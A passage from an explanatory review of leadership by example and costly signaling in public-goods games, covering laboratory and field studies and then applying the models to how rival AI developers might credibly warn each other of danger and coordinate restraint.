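| Chance that the other's estimate is higher than his | 67% | 50% |
| His expected payoff from joining | 0.32 | −0.05 |

A follower whose own estimate is rough learns a lot from the leader's act. The act rules out negative values, so he raises his expectation and thinks the other follower's estimate is probably higher than his. He joins even though he fears that the other follower is cautious.

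If his estimate is precise, he was already almost certain that θ was positive, and he learns almost nothing from the leader. But he still doesn't know whether the other follower's estimate is above or below his own, so he thinks there is only an even chance that the other will join. He needs a 60% chance, so he stays out. Kyriazis and Lou use "signaling effect" for what followers learn from the leader and "miscoordination effect" for followers' doubts about each other.

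A leader who expects her followers to behave like this may not act. With a typical error of 0.05, the cautious followers in this example join only if their estimates are above 0.25. When θ is 0.2, each has about a 16% chance of joining, and the leader would expect to lose 0.64 by acting. She stays out, although all three would have gained if everyone had acted. Kyriazis and Lou call this an information trap. They add that followers may also go wrong after a leader stays out, because they can't tell whether she knew the project was bad or feared that nobody would follow her.

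The trap is impossible only if the followers' estimates are rough enough. With n followers and a typical error of σ, the condition that follows from their formulas is that

σ × (u + φ(u)/Φ(u)) > (n − 1)/(2n) × Φ(u)

for every u, where u is a follower's estimate divided by σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The left side is the value he expects after seeing the leader act. The right side is what he expects to lose because other followers with lower estimates stay out. The condition holds if σ is above about 0.17 with two followers, or about 0.31 with ten. More followers make coordination harder, so their own information has to be worse for the leader's act to outweigh their doubts.

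Below that level, both the trap and the efficient outcome are possible. Kyriazis and Lou ask which choices are rationalizable, meaning that a player could justify them with some belief in which the other players are rational too. With precise estimates, both acting and staying out are rationalizable for a range of positive values.

*The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, gave a more optimistic result. However precise the followers' estimates are, there is only one equilibrium in which every player acts above some cut-off, and it is the efficient one. To see why, suppose the leader acted only above some positive value z. At z she would just break even, so the chance that a given follower failed to join would equal z. Followers who saw her act would know that the value was above z, and so would expect to gain more than they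 could lose if other followers failed to join. They would all join, and she would have no reason to hold back.

The trap therefore depends on the players misjudging each other. The followers in the example think the leader acts at any positive value, but she holds back because she thinks they are timid. If they knew how reluctant she was, they would find her act much more convincing. Such mistakes are easier to imagine among people who meet once than among those who have watched each other make many decisions.

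Kyriazis and Lou extend the model to a leader who has only her own estimate of the value. They find that the outcome still depends on whether what followers learn from her outweighs their doubts about each other.

Better information can thus make followers less willing to join for two different reasons. An observer can tell them apart by asking whether a follower would join if he were certain that everyone else would. In the three-person investment game, a follower who knew that the value was average would still hold back, because he would get 15 instead of 13. In Kyriazis and Lou's model, he would join whenever the value was positive, and he stays out only because he doubts that the others will join. In that case, the observer would need to know how precise the followers' estimates are, how many followers there are, and whether they think the leader would have acted on a barely worthwhile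 project.

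## 2002 to 2025: later tests in the laboratory and in the field

In the 2007 experiment, going first raised contributions only when the leader knew more than the follower. In experiments where everyone knew the project's value, having one person go first sometimes raised contributions and sometimes hardly changed them, but followers almost always gave more after a larger contribution from the leader. Followers may therefore copy a leader who knows no more than they do, so a later experiment supports signaling only if its design can separate such copying from learning about the project's value.

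### The three-person game played for money

Komai and Grossman (2008), in *Leadership and Gender*, had people play the three-person investment game from the previous section for dollars. They ran eight sessions, each with 15 participants and ten rounds, and participants got new partners and roles in every round. In half the sessions, followers learned whether the leader was a man or a woman.

Leaders invested in 119 of 127 high-value projects and in one of 133 low-value ones. When a leader invested, the chance that a follower would invest rose by about 74 percentage points if the follower didn't know the leader's sex and 67 points if the follower did. In the Nottingham experiment of 2007, the rise was 73 points.

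Average projects were riskier for the leader than high-value ones. Investing in an average project was better than holding back only if each follower was at least 62.5% likely to join her, compared with about 25% for a high-value one. Komai and Grossman's estimates imply that followers who didn't know the leader's sex copied about 70% of investments. At that rate, a leader with an average project gained only about 60 cents by investing.

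Women were less willing to take this risk when followers knew their sex. The same estimates imply that women invested in about 71% of average projects when their sex was hidden and about 44% when it was known, while men invested in about 60% either way. Followers treated men and women alike. Komai and Grossman think that the women expected less cooperation from followers than they would have received. If so, women sometimes refused to invest because they doubted that followers would cooperate, and followers who took the refusal as bad news about the project were wrong.

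Since the leader was always informed and the followers never were, this experiment can't separate learning from reciprocity. Grossman and colleagues came closer in 2011 by letting the leader decide whether her followers would learn the value. In their experiment, 222 people in 74 groups played the game once. Followers always saw whether the leader had invested, but they didn't know that she chose whether they saw the value, so her decision to hide it couldn't itself influence them. The table shows what followers did when the value was average.

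| Leader's choice | Were followers told the value? | Followers | Followers who invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested | yes | 18 | 6 (33%) |
| Invested | no | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Held back | yes | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Held back | no | 40 | 5 (13%) |

These rates resemble those in Nottingham, where a third of informed followers and four-fifths of uninformed ones copied the leader's contribution. They again suggest that most copying came from learning and a minority from reciprocity. But only eight uninformed followers saw a leader invest in an average project. By Grossman and colleagues' test, a difference as large as the one between 33% and 75% would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 9%. The comparison needs repeating with many more groups.

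Few leaders took advantage of their followers' ignorance. Of the 41 with average projects, only four hid the value and invested, the best choice in theory. At the rates in the table, this would have earned a leader $11 on average, compared with about $10.50 for hiding the value and not investing. The gain was small, and the leader risked ending up with $5 if neither follower joined. Nine leaders revealed that the value was average and invested anyway, which would have earned less than $8 on average at these rates.

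Hiding the value also worked only because followers didn't know that leaders could reveal it. All 20 leaders with high-value projects revealed the value, so investing without revealing it was a bad sign. Of the five leaders who did this, four had an average project and one had a low-value project.

In *Leadership and group size*, Komai and Grossman (2009) found that followers more often refused to follow the leader in larger groups. They attribute this to a widening gap between what the leader gains from cooperation and what each follower gains. Komai and Stegeman's credibility condition predicts the same pattern. According to Abe and colleagues, experiments by Komai, Grossman and Deters also support the prediction that a group does better with one informed leader than with every member informed.

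### When nobody appoints the leader

In these games, the experimenters decided who would lead. Abe and colleagues let participants decide whether to go first, in a game where each member of a pair has part of the information. For illustration, suppose each player privately receives good or bad news. The project's value is 5 if both have good news, 3 if one does and 1 if neither does. A contribution costs 2.5 and brings each player that value.

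A player with good news knows the value is at least 3, so she contributes at once, while a player with bad news waits. If his partner contributes, he learns that the value is 3 and contributes too. If his partner also waits, he concludes that the value is 1 and keeps his money. He has no reason to bluff by going first, because if his partner also had bad news and copied him, he would get back only 2 for his 2.5. The player more confident in the project therefore becomes the leader without anybody appointing her.

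Abe and colleagues found that participants behaved as in the equilibrium where the more confident player leads, although this is only one of several equilibria, and in another nobody leads. When both players knew the value, this pattern of leading and following disappeared.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because in the illustration a contribution that benefits the pair also benefits the contributor. When players know the value, there is therefore no sacrifice for a partner to repay. Abe and colleagues' other control is a better test of reciprocity. They changed the cost of contributing so that it could be good for the pair but bad for the contributor. The theory then predicted no leadership, but some remained. They estimate that about a quarter of participants were willing to go first in the hope that a partner would return the favour. They attribute most of the leadership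 in the main treatment to signaling, but that estimate suggests that reciprocity explains part of it.

### Words, restraint and a leader's record

In a 2011 article, Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters studied what informed leaders say about a project's value. They used a two-player game much like the one in Nottingham, in which the leader contributes first and can also send the follower a message. A leader with a middle-value project has a reason to hide its value, because a follower who knew it would do better to keep his money. These leaders often exaggerated the value when messages had to be precise, and became vague when vague messages were allowed. Leaders with a high-value project stayed precise even when they could be vague.

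Followers could have worked out what the leader's vagueness accidentally revealed, but they ignored her messages and went on copying her contributions. As a result, contributions stayed high and the pair did better. This fits Hermalin's argument that followers should trust what a leader does more than what she says.

A leader who meets the same followers repeatedly has more reason to be careful about what she says. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, put 690 people into groups of five investors and one advisor. Each investor either kept 7 units of money or invested them. Investing paid one unit for each person who invested, plus the quality of the investment, a whole number from 0 to 5. The advisor saw an estimate of the quality that was right 80% of the time, and then recommended investing or not, at no cost to herself.

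The advisor earned 10 units if everyone invested and 2 otherwise, except when the quality was 0, when she earned 10 only if nobody invested. She was therefore tempted to mislead the investors when the quality was 1, because if all five followed her advice to invest, she got 10 instead of 2, while each of them got 6 instead of 7.

Most advisors resisted at least some of these temptations. In the four main treatments, only 12 of 84 consistently recommended investing whenever they would gain from it, while 44 consistently set a higher threshold. Among groups that had rarely invested before they had an advisor, the advisors who recommended investing whenever their estimate was 2 or more earned the most. They gave up an immediate gain when the estimate was 1, but investors followed their later advice more often.

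After an advisor recommended a poor investment, fewer investors followed her next two recommendations to invest, but the effect then faded. When advisors moved to a new group whose members could see their records, those who had given no bad advice in their first 20 rounds persuaded an average of 4.1 of the five investors, compared with 2.9 for those who had given bad advice at least twice.

To rule out the possibility that rash advisors had simply kept giving bad advice to their new groups, Cooper and colleagues isolated the bad advice that came from misleading estimates. It hurt advisors' credibility too, so honest leaders can lose credibility through bad luck. More accurate information helped them keep it. When the estimate was right 90% of the time, investors followed advice more often, and investors and advisors both earned more, even after allowing for the smaller number of mistakes.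 Letting the advisor report her estimate, or showing it to investors afterwards, made no significant difference to what investors or advisors earned.

This is evidence about reputation rather than leading by example, because the advisor contributes nothing. It supports Hermalin's idea that a leader will give up a profitable lie to protect her record. But one follow-up treatment complicates explanations based on information alone. When investors saw the same estimate as the advisor, an average of 4.00 of them followed a recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 when only she saw it.

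The advisor was still useful to informed investors because nobody in this game profits by investing alone, and her recommendation helped them coordinate, as a leader's investment does in Komai and Stegeman's model. Players in the two-player Nottingham game didn't need to coordinate, because what each gained by contributing didn't depend on whether the other contributed.

### Why donors might follow a large gift

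Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know exactly what the leader and the followers know, and they have more explanations to rule out. The table lists the main alternative explanations and a way to distinguish each from learning about the project.

| Why people might give more after a visible first gift | A way to separate it from learning |
|---|---|
| Threshold: the project needs a fixed sum, and the gift brings it within reach | Use a project that benefits from any amount |
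| Coordination: the gift makes them expect others to give | Give followers the leader's information |
| Reciprocity: they want to repay the leader's generosity | Give followers the leader's information |
| Status: they want to please or resemble someone they admire | Change the leader and keep the gift the same |
| Selection: people who make such gifts also have better projects or campaign harder | Choose at random which projects get a gift |

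Thresholds probably matter a lot for seed money. In a field experiment published in 2002, John List and David Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university's capital campaign. They varied how much of the goal the letters said was already raised. Contributions were nearly six times as large when this seed money covered 67% of the goal as when it covered 10%.

List and Lucking-Reiley were testing a theory about thresholds, not signaling. If a university has only $300 toward a $3,000 computer, a donor may expect the campaign to fail and her gift to achieve nothing. Her gift is much more likely to help buy the computer if the university already has $2,000. In the experiment, promising to refund gifts if the campaign fell short raised contributions by about 20%, which suggests that some donors worried about failure. Donors may also have taken a large seed as a sign that somebody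 well informed thought highly of the project, but the experiment can't show how much this mattered.

Dean Karlan and List later found that a development charity raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the source of a matching gift than when it left the donor anonymous. Thresholds can't easily explain this difference, but status can, since people may like to give alongside a famous donor.

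If donors did learn something about the charity, it may have been because they trusted the foundation to investigate charities before supporting them. They probably didn't learn it from the foundation's sacrifice, which was trivial given its wealth. Vesterlund's leader shows that she has investigated by making a large gift, but a donor already trusted to investigate may not need to.

### Elected leaders in Bolivia

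Jack and Recalde (2015) ran the closest field counterpart to the laboratory comparison, reported in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They worked with 580 people in 52 rural Bolivian communities, each of which elects an unpaid president. Participants earned 35 bolivianos, a little less than a day's farm wage, for answering a questionnaire, and could give any part of it towards environmental books for the local school. Each book cost 10 bolivianos, so even a small total bought some books.

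Some groups gave privately. In others, either the president or a randomly chosen member announced a gift first, and the rest then gave privately. The average gifts, in bolivianos, were as follows:

| | No leader | Random member leads | President leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's gift | – | 10.56 | 14.28 |
| Other members' gifts | 7.77 | 7.39 | 7.84 |
| All gifts | 7.77 | 7.96 | 8.99 |

Jack and Recalde report that groups gave about 20% more in total when the president led. Most of the increase came from the president's own gift, and the other members' average gift hardly changed.

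The average combines responses in opposite directions. Compared with people who gave without a leader, followers were 15 percentage points more likely to give at least 10 bolivianos if the president had done so, and 18 points less likely if the president had given less. But the presidents chose their own gifts. Jack and Recalde compared groups within the same community, which removes differences in generosity between communities, but something about a particular group could still have influenced both the president and the followers.

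To test for signaling, Jack and Recalde let half of the participants, always including the leader, inspect the books for five minutes before anyone gave. If followers used the leader's gift to judge the books, those who hadn't seen the books should have responded to it more strongly.

With presidents, the results partly fit this prediction. After a small gift from the president, followers who hadn't seen the books were less likely to give at least 10 bolivianos than those who had. But after a large gift, both kinds of follower became more likely to do so, which suggests some motive besides learning about the books, such as reciprocity or the president's status. With randomly chosen leaders, the pattern didn't fit signaling at all. The groups were too small to estimate precisely how much the inspection changed followers' responses.

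Jack and Recalde argue that their test may understate signaling, for two reasons. Followers who hadn't seen the books didn't know that the leader had, so they had less reason to learn from the leader's gift. And followers who had seen the books may still have thought that the president was a better judge of them, or knew more about what the school needed. The second point is plausible, since 12% of presidents were also teachers, and it means that a response from an informed follower doesn't prove reciprocity. Five minutes with a book can't give followers all of the leader's information about its value, as an experimenter can in the laboratory.

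Randomly chosen leaders who resembled a typical president, for example in education and wealth, influenced followers about as much as presidents did, so holding office was not the only source of influence. Their status may explain this, or followers may have expected educated people to know more about schoolbooks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary what followers believe a leader knows while keeping the leader the same.

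### Teachers who give to their own projects

In *Self-Donations and Charitable Contributions in Online Crowdfunding* (2024), Liu, Gao and Rao studied 465,530 projects on DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom materials. This is the largest body of evidence on leading gifts in this literature. Teachers can donate to their own projects and did so in 205,032 of them. The money goes towards materials for the teacher's own class, but she can't get it back if the project succeeds.

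Liu and colleagues think a teacher's gifts to her own project show how dedicated she is. Donors want their money to help students, and how much it helps depends on how well the teacher uses the materials. A dedicated teacher cares more about getting the project funded, so she is more willing to put in her own money.

In Hermalin's model, the signal would be weaker if the leader might be acting out of generosity. Here, donors may also want to know how generous a teacher is towards her students, so a gift that reveals her generosity can still be good news.

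The next donation came about 9 hours sooner after a teacher's gift than after other gifts to the same project, a reduction of about 15% from the average wait of 59 hours. The next donation was also larger. Liu and colleagues found that 89% of projects with a gift from the teacher reached their goal, compared with 85% of the others. After they allowed for differences between projects, the odds of success were about 57% higher for projects with a teacher's gift.

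Other donors can respond to the teacher's gift as a signal only if they know it is hers. About a fifth of teachers' gifts were anonymous, and these did not speed up the next donation. This is the study's strongest evidence against a threshold effect, because an anonymous gift brings the project just as close to its goal as a visible one.

A teacher's gift made less difference to a project's success if she had already completed many projects, and the estimates imply that the effect disappears after about 17 completed projects. A possible explanation is that donors can judge an experienced teacher by her record. The effect was also stronger early in a campaign, when donors had less information.

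Liu and colleagues also checked whether teachers who gave to their own projects were more dedicated. They couldn't observe how well teachers used the materials, so they looked at which teachers later wrote to donors about what their gifts had achieved. About 55% of those who had given to their own projects did so, compared with 29% of those who hadn't. This is indirect evidence, because a teacher who writes to donors may not run a better project.

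Several of their other checks weaken rival explanations. The effect remained in projects with no local donors, where few people are likely to have given because they knew the teacher. It also remained when they looked only at the first two donations to each project, before donors had much of a crowd to follow, and in projects by teachers who were new to the site.

Reciprocity and selection are harder to rule out. Donors may have rewarded a teacher for sharing the cost, regardless of what they inferred from her gift about her dedication. The gifts were not randomly assigned either, and a teacher who has just donated may also be emailing friends and sharing her page, which would bring in the next donation sooner even if donors ignored her gift. Liu and colleagues found no unusual changes in traffic to the whole website around teachers' gifts, but a few extra visitors to one project would not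 be visible in site-wide traffic.

Comparing visible and anonymous gifts doesn't settle this either, because teachers who want their gifts to be seen may also promote their projects more. In a better test, the website would recruit teachers who agreed to be either named or anonymous, then choose at random whose gifts to identify. If donors who saw the teacher's name still gave sooner, her campaigning couldn't explain the difference. To separate learning from reciprocity, the website would also have to give some donors good independent evidence of her dedication.

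## 2019 to 2026: applying the argument to rival AI developers

Unlike a teacher who gives to her own DonorsChoose project, an AI developer that wants to convince its rivals of a danger competes with those it hopes to persuade. The developer usually gains when a rival delays a product, whether or not the danger is real, so the rival has a reason for doubt that the followers in Hermalin's team did not have.

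### Costly signals in writing on AI

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, describes safety as a collective action problem. Companies may all prefer to release only safe systems and still rush, because each fears that the others will beat it to market. The three argue that a company is more likely to take precautions if it trusts its competitors to do the same and would gain little by skipping them. To build trust, they suggest that companies show how much they invest in safety and publicly commit to high standards. But a careless company could make the same commitments unless it would lose more than it gained by making them.

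In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy. Its brief classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost. One of its three case studies covers what private companies signal when they develop and release language models. The brief warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, so an observer can misjudge what an act was worth to the company.

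In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argued that a company's declaration of ethical principles is informative only if companies that make it behave differently from those that don't. Signals that require little sacrifice are easy to fake, while those that require a large sacrifice may be incompatible with staying competitive. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024, Brundage argued that developers would cut fewer corners if they could see that their competitors were being careful. He called finding ways to show this care an urgent priority.

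These writers mostly ask how a developer can show that it is careful or means no harm. A developer that has found a danger has to convince others instead that there is a good reason to be careful.

### Restraint as the shared project

Suppose one developer, the leader, has better evidence than its rival, the follower, about a danger that would hurt them both. The leader's models may be more advanced, or it may have tested them more thoroughly. The shared project is restraint, such as delaying a model or using a slower and safer training method. The project's value depends on the size of the risk, because restraint prevents more harm when the danger is greater. Evidence that AI is more dangerous therefore makes the project look more valuable.

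The value includes only the harm that a developer would itself suffer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that a lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing labs get through the period of AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they put into research would extend it to 69 months. So even developers that know exactly how large the risk is have a reason to free ride.

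### A leader who gains when the rival slows down

The two-player game from Nottingham, in which each contribution returned 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to both players, can represent this situation with two additions. This extension is an illustration and is not from the published literature. Let m be 0 if the risk is nil, 0.75 if it is moderate and 1.5 if it is severe. The three levels are equally likely, and only the leader knows which is the true one.

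- The leader gets m for each developer that slows down, pays 1 if it slows down itself, and gains k if the rival slows down.
- The rival gets m for each developer that slows down, and pays c if it slows down itself.

The competitive gain, k, is what the leader gets from facing a slower rival, even if there is no risk. The rival may also gain when the leader slows down, but it already has that gain when it chooses, so the gain doesn't affect the rival's choice. In the original game, k was 0 and c was 1.

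The rival follows if the value it expects after seeing the leader slow down is more than c. If only leaders who know of a moderate or severe risk slow down, that value is 1.125. It falls to 2.25/(2 + b) if a leader who knows there is no risk also slows down with probability b.

If c is 1 and k is below 1, the rival can still tell a real risk from no risk by whether the leader slows down. A leader who knows there is no risk would lose 1 by slowing down and gain at most k, so it carries on. The other steps are the same as in the original game, so the leader slows down if the risk is moderate or severe, and the rival follows. With a moderate risk, the leader loses a net 0.25 by slowing down and gains 0.75 + k from the rival's response.

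Now let k be 2. If the rival always followed, a leader who knew the risk was nil would pay 1, gain 2 and therefore always bluff. But then the rival would learn nothing, expect a value of 0.75 and carry on. In equilibrium, the leader bluffs just often enough to leave the rival undecided:

2.25/(2 + b) = 1, so b = 1/4.

The rival follows with a probability q that leaves the bluffing leader undecided:

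2q = 1, so q = 1/2.

A leader with evidence of a real risk always slows down, since even when the risk is moderate, it accepts a net loss of 0.25 for a one in two chance of gaining 2.75. Only one slowdown in nine is a bluff, but the rival still ignores half of all slowdowns. A larger k would make the rival follow less often, since q, the probability that it follows, is 1/k. With a k of 4, an honest leader would persuade the rival only a quarter of the time. Bluffing would not increase, because the bluffing rate b depends only on c.

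If slowing down costs the rival 1.25 and k is still 2, an estimate of 1.125 is no longer enough. The rival will follow only if a leader who knows of a moderate risk sometimes carries on. Let w be the probability that this leader slows down. The rival is undecided when

(0.75w + 1.5)/(w + 1) = 1.25, so w = 1/2.

The leader with a moderate risk is undecided when its net cost equals what it expects to gain from the rival:

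0.25 = (0.75 + 2)q, so q = 1/11.

A leader who knows the risk is nil never bluffs here, because a one-in-eleven chance of gaining 2 isn't worth 1. If the competitive gain k were 0, the rival would follow one time in three. The gain makes the rival follow less often because a smaller chance of success is now enough to tempt a leader who knows the risk is moderate.

When c is above 1.5, the rival never follows, because it would lose more by slowing down than it would gain, even if the risk is severe. The leader then slows down only if the risk is severe. The rival can infer exactly how bad the risk is, but it carries on anyway.

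| Rival's cost (c) | Leader's gain (k) | Leader slows down if risk is nil / moderate / severe | Rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 | never / always / always | always |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 / always / always | 1 in 2 |
| 1.25 | 2 | never / 1 in 2 / always | 1 in 11 |
| above 1.5 | any | never / never / always | never |

The last row may describe close competitors best. If all of the leader's competitive gain is business that the rival loses, and slowing down otherwise costs both of them the same, then c is 1 + k. The leader would be tempted to bluff only if k were above 1, but then c would be above 2 and the rival would never follow. For the rival to always follow, k would have to be below 0.125. Bluffing is a problem mainly when the rival's product hurts the leader more than it benefits the rival, as a cheap imitation might if it forced the leader to cut its prices. In this example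 at least, a direct competitor is more likely to carry on because slowing down costs too much than because it doubts the warning.

### Which costs carry information

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four kinds of cost as CSET. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
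| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Investment in facilities for testing |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost, depending on what it does | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Patell and Guest write about signals of a state's intentions, asking how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs and instalment costs work badly for this purpose, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, and so would accept at least as large a loss. Tied hands and reducible costs can change what the state later wants to do, but only if the penalty is larger than what it could gain from domination.

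A developer that knows the risk is nil resembles the aggressive state, since it too wants others to believe something false. But in the extended game it gains only k from being believed, while an honest leader gains k + m. The bluffer could gain more than the honest leader if a catastrophe would destroy the profits that make a slower rival valuable. Suppose m is 1.5, and k is 2 when the risk is nil but only 0.4 when it is severe. Being followed is then worth 2 to the bluffer and 1.9 to the honest leader, so the bluffer would match any amount the honest leader was willing to spend on something useless, and rivals couldn't use such spending to tell them apart.

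Slowing down could be evidence of danger because it reduces the danger as well as costing money. If the risk is severe, the leader gains 0.5 from its own restraint even if nobody follows, while a leader who knows there is no risk loses 1. A safety measure is therefore better evidence of danger than an equally expensive advertising campaign warning of it.

Reducible costs could deter bluffing more directly. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A developer could deposit a stake and get it back if independent evaluators confirmed its warning. When c is 1 and k is 2, a bluff that the rival always followed would give the leader a net gain of 1, so a stake just above 1 would deter it if the evaluators never made mistakes. If they caught only half of all bluffs, the stake would have to exceed 2. The stake's return should depend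 on the evidence rather than on whether a disaster happens, because successful restraint may prevent the disaster.

Patell and Guest also point out that intentions can change, especially once a state has much more power. This matters less for a warning, since the danger doesn't depend on who runs the company, but just as much for any promise to keep withholding a model.

### Why warnings look manipulative

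*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. One lab's evidence of imminent danger won't lead to joint action if the other suspects that the evidence exaggerates the risk, and competition makes that suspicion reasonable.

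The paper describes two ways warnings fail. In the first, which it calls a hysteresis trap, each lab is so afraid of losing its place in the race that it sets its risk threshold for acting too high. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce a coordinated response. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the rival believes the leader but carries on.

In the second, a lab selects what it discloses to make the danger look worse, and the other lab stops trusting the evidence they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that a test raises the alarm 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. One alarm then raises the chance of danger to 90%. But a lab that runs 20 independent tests has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm when there is no danger. If the lab might show only the alarming result, that result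 raises the chance of danger only to about 53%. The reported result is real in both cases, but the rival doesn't know how many reassuring results the lab has left out.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to verifying the evidence itself. The extended game suggests one reason. Let c be 1 and k be 2 again, and suppose the rival has some chance of discovering m before it must choose. If it finds that there is no risk, the bluff fails.

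| Chance that the rival discovers m | Leader bluffs if risk is nil | Rival slows down if risk is moderate | Rival slows down if risk is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Once the rival's chance of discovering m is above one half, the leader would lose more than it gains by bluffing, so a rival that hasn't discovered m can safely follow. Improving the rival's own tests beyond that point has a drawback, because a rival that discovers a moderate risk carries on. Restraint would gain it only 0.75 and lose it 1, although the two developers would jointly gain 1.5 from it. In this example, the most useful rival might catch a bluff but often still has to rely on the leader.

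This also limits who can lead. A developer far ahead of its rivals may be the first to see a new danger, but those rivals may be the least able to check its findings. The paper also offers a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

### What else a safety measure reveals

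When a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, it also shows its rivals that it has built something powerful. They may learn that a capability is within reach, or how far behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how such knowledge affects a race between states that must each trade safety against speed. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the same approach to AI.

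In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, learning about a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Competitors that discover they are far apart compete less, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change who wins, while those that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in 2016 that a race is more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public. In the newer model, this holds only when a small lead makes victory much more likely. When a small lead matters less, the first effect outweighs the second.

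The same act can therefore raise both the rival's estimate of the danger and its estimate of the prize. If c is 1 and k is 0.5, the rival always follows. If the rival also concludes from the leader's announcement that carrying on is worth more, c rises to 1.25 and the rival follows only one time in five. A developer that wants to warn others would do better to describe the danger while revealing little about how it built the model, although this makes the warning harder to check.

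People who learn that they are behind may also react less calmly than the model assumes. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs played companies that chose safe or unsafe development over about ten rounds, and the company with the most development steps won. The experiment found that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. If companies behave like this, showing rivals that they are far behind is less reassuring than theory suggests.

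A developer may also delay for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer waiting for its rivals to take the first risk does not want them to follow its example, so an observer who took its delay as a warning would be mistaken.

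### When everyone believes in the danger

A leader may convince its rival of the danger and still not slow it down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players deploy early even though they expect a net loss, because the winner takes everything and waiting is worth little.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 10. If either deploys early, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses 50, an expected loss of 10 each. If both deploy early, each has an even chance of the prize and expects 5 − 10 = −5. If only one deploys early, the one that waits expects −10. If both wait, they share the prize safely and get 5 each.

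A developer that expects the other to deploy will therefore deploy too. Doubling the risk to 40% lowers its payoff from −5 to −15 if it deploys and from −10 to −20 if it does not, so deploying is still better by 5. Because it bears the danger in either case, a warning gives it no reason to stop unless the warning also changes what it expects the other developer to do.

In the extended game, by contrast, each developer's restraint reduces the danger whatever the other does, so a rival that is frightened enough will slow down alone. The two sets of assumptions lead to different advice. Persuading one rival to slow down is worthwhile if each additional developer adds to the risk, but if the danger depends only on the most advanced model, one developer that carries on can undo everybody else's restraint.

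The second assumption can also help leadership. Suppose there are only two developers and each gets 2m if both slow down, but the risk doesn't fall if only one does. Once the leader has slowed down, the rival's choice determines whether the risk falls. If k is 2 and c is 1.25, there is now an equilibrium in which the leader always slows down and the rival always follows, even though the rival has learned nothing about the risk. But there is another equilibrium in which neither slows down, because the rival would interpret a slowdown by the leader as a bluff.

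*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this kind of coordination problem when both firms already know how dangerous the technology is. In the model, risk comes from the most advanced developer, stopping is permanent, and each firm's profit falls when its rival advances. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first. If they can see each other stop immediately, every equilibrium ends the race at a limited level of technology. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

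In the next version of the model, each firm fears that the other may never stop. With too little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop together or race forever. With enough trust, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a rival that wants to stop will do so once it learns that the first firm has stopped. Here the first firm leads by showing that it has stopped, without telling its rival anything new about the risk.

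Better monitoring doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at about one in twelve. If detecting a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, stopping together is possible. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is a race, because each firm would rather wait and check that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

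Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is somewhat more hopeful. In its model, firms can pause and restart, and there is no danger as long as AI capabilities don't get ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at 60% of the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would reduce profit growth to 12%, so both firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 8% a year.

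At an intermediate level of risk, rival AI developers may still race, because racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher level of risk. A leader's evidence can therefore matter even among determined competitors, if it moves the rival's estimate of the risk from one range to another. A firm can also benefit from pausing alone, because its rival wants to avoid disaster too. A pause is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, since a firm that secretly carries on can build a larger lead before the other responds.

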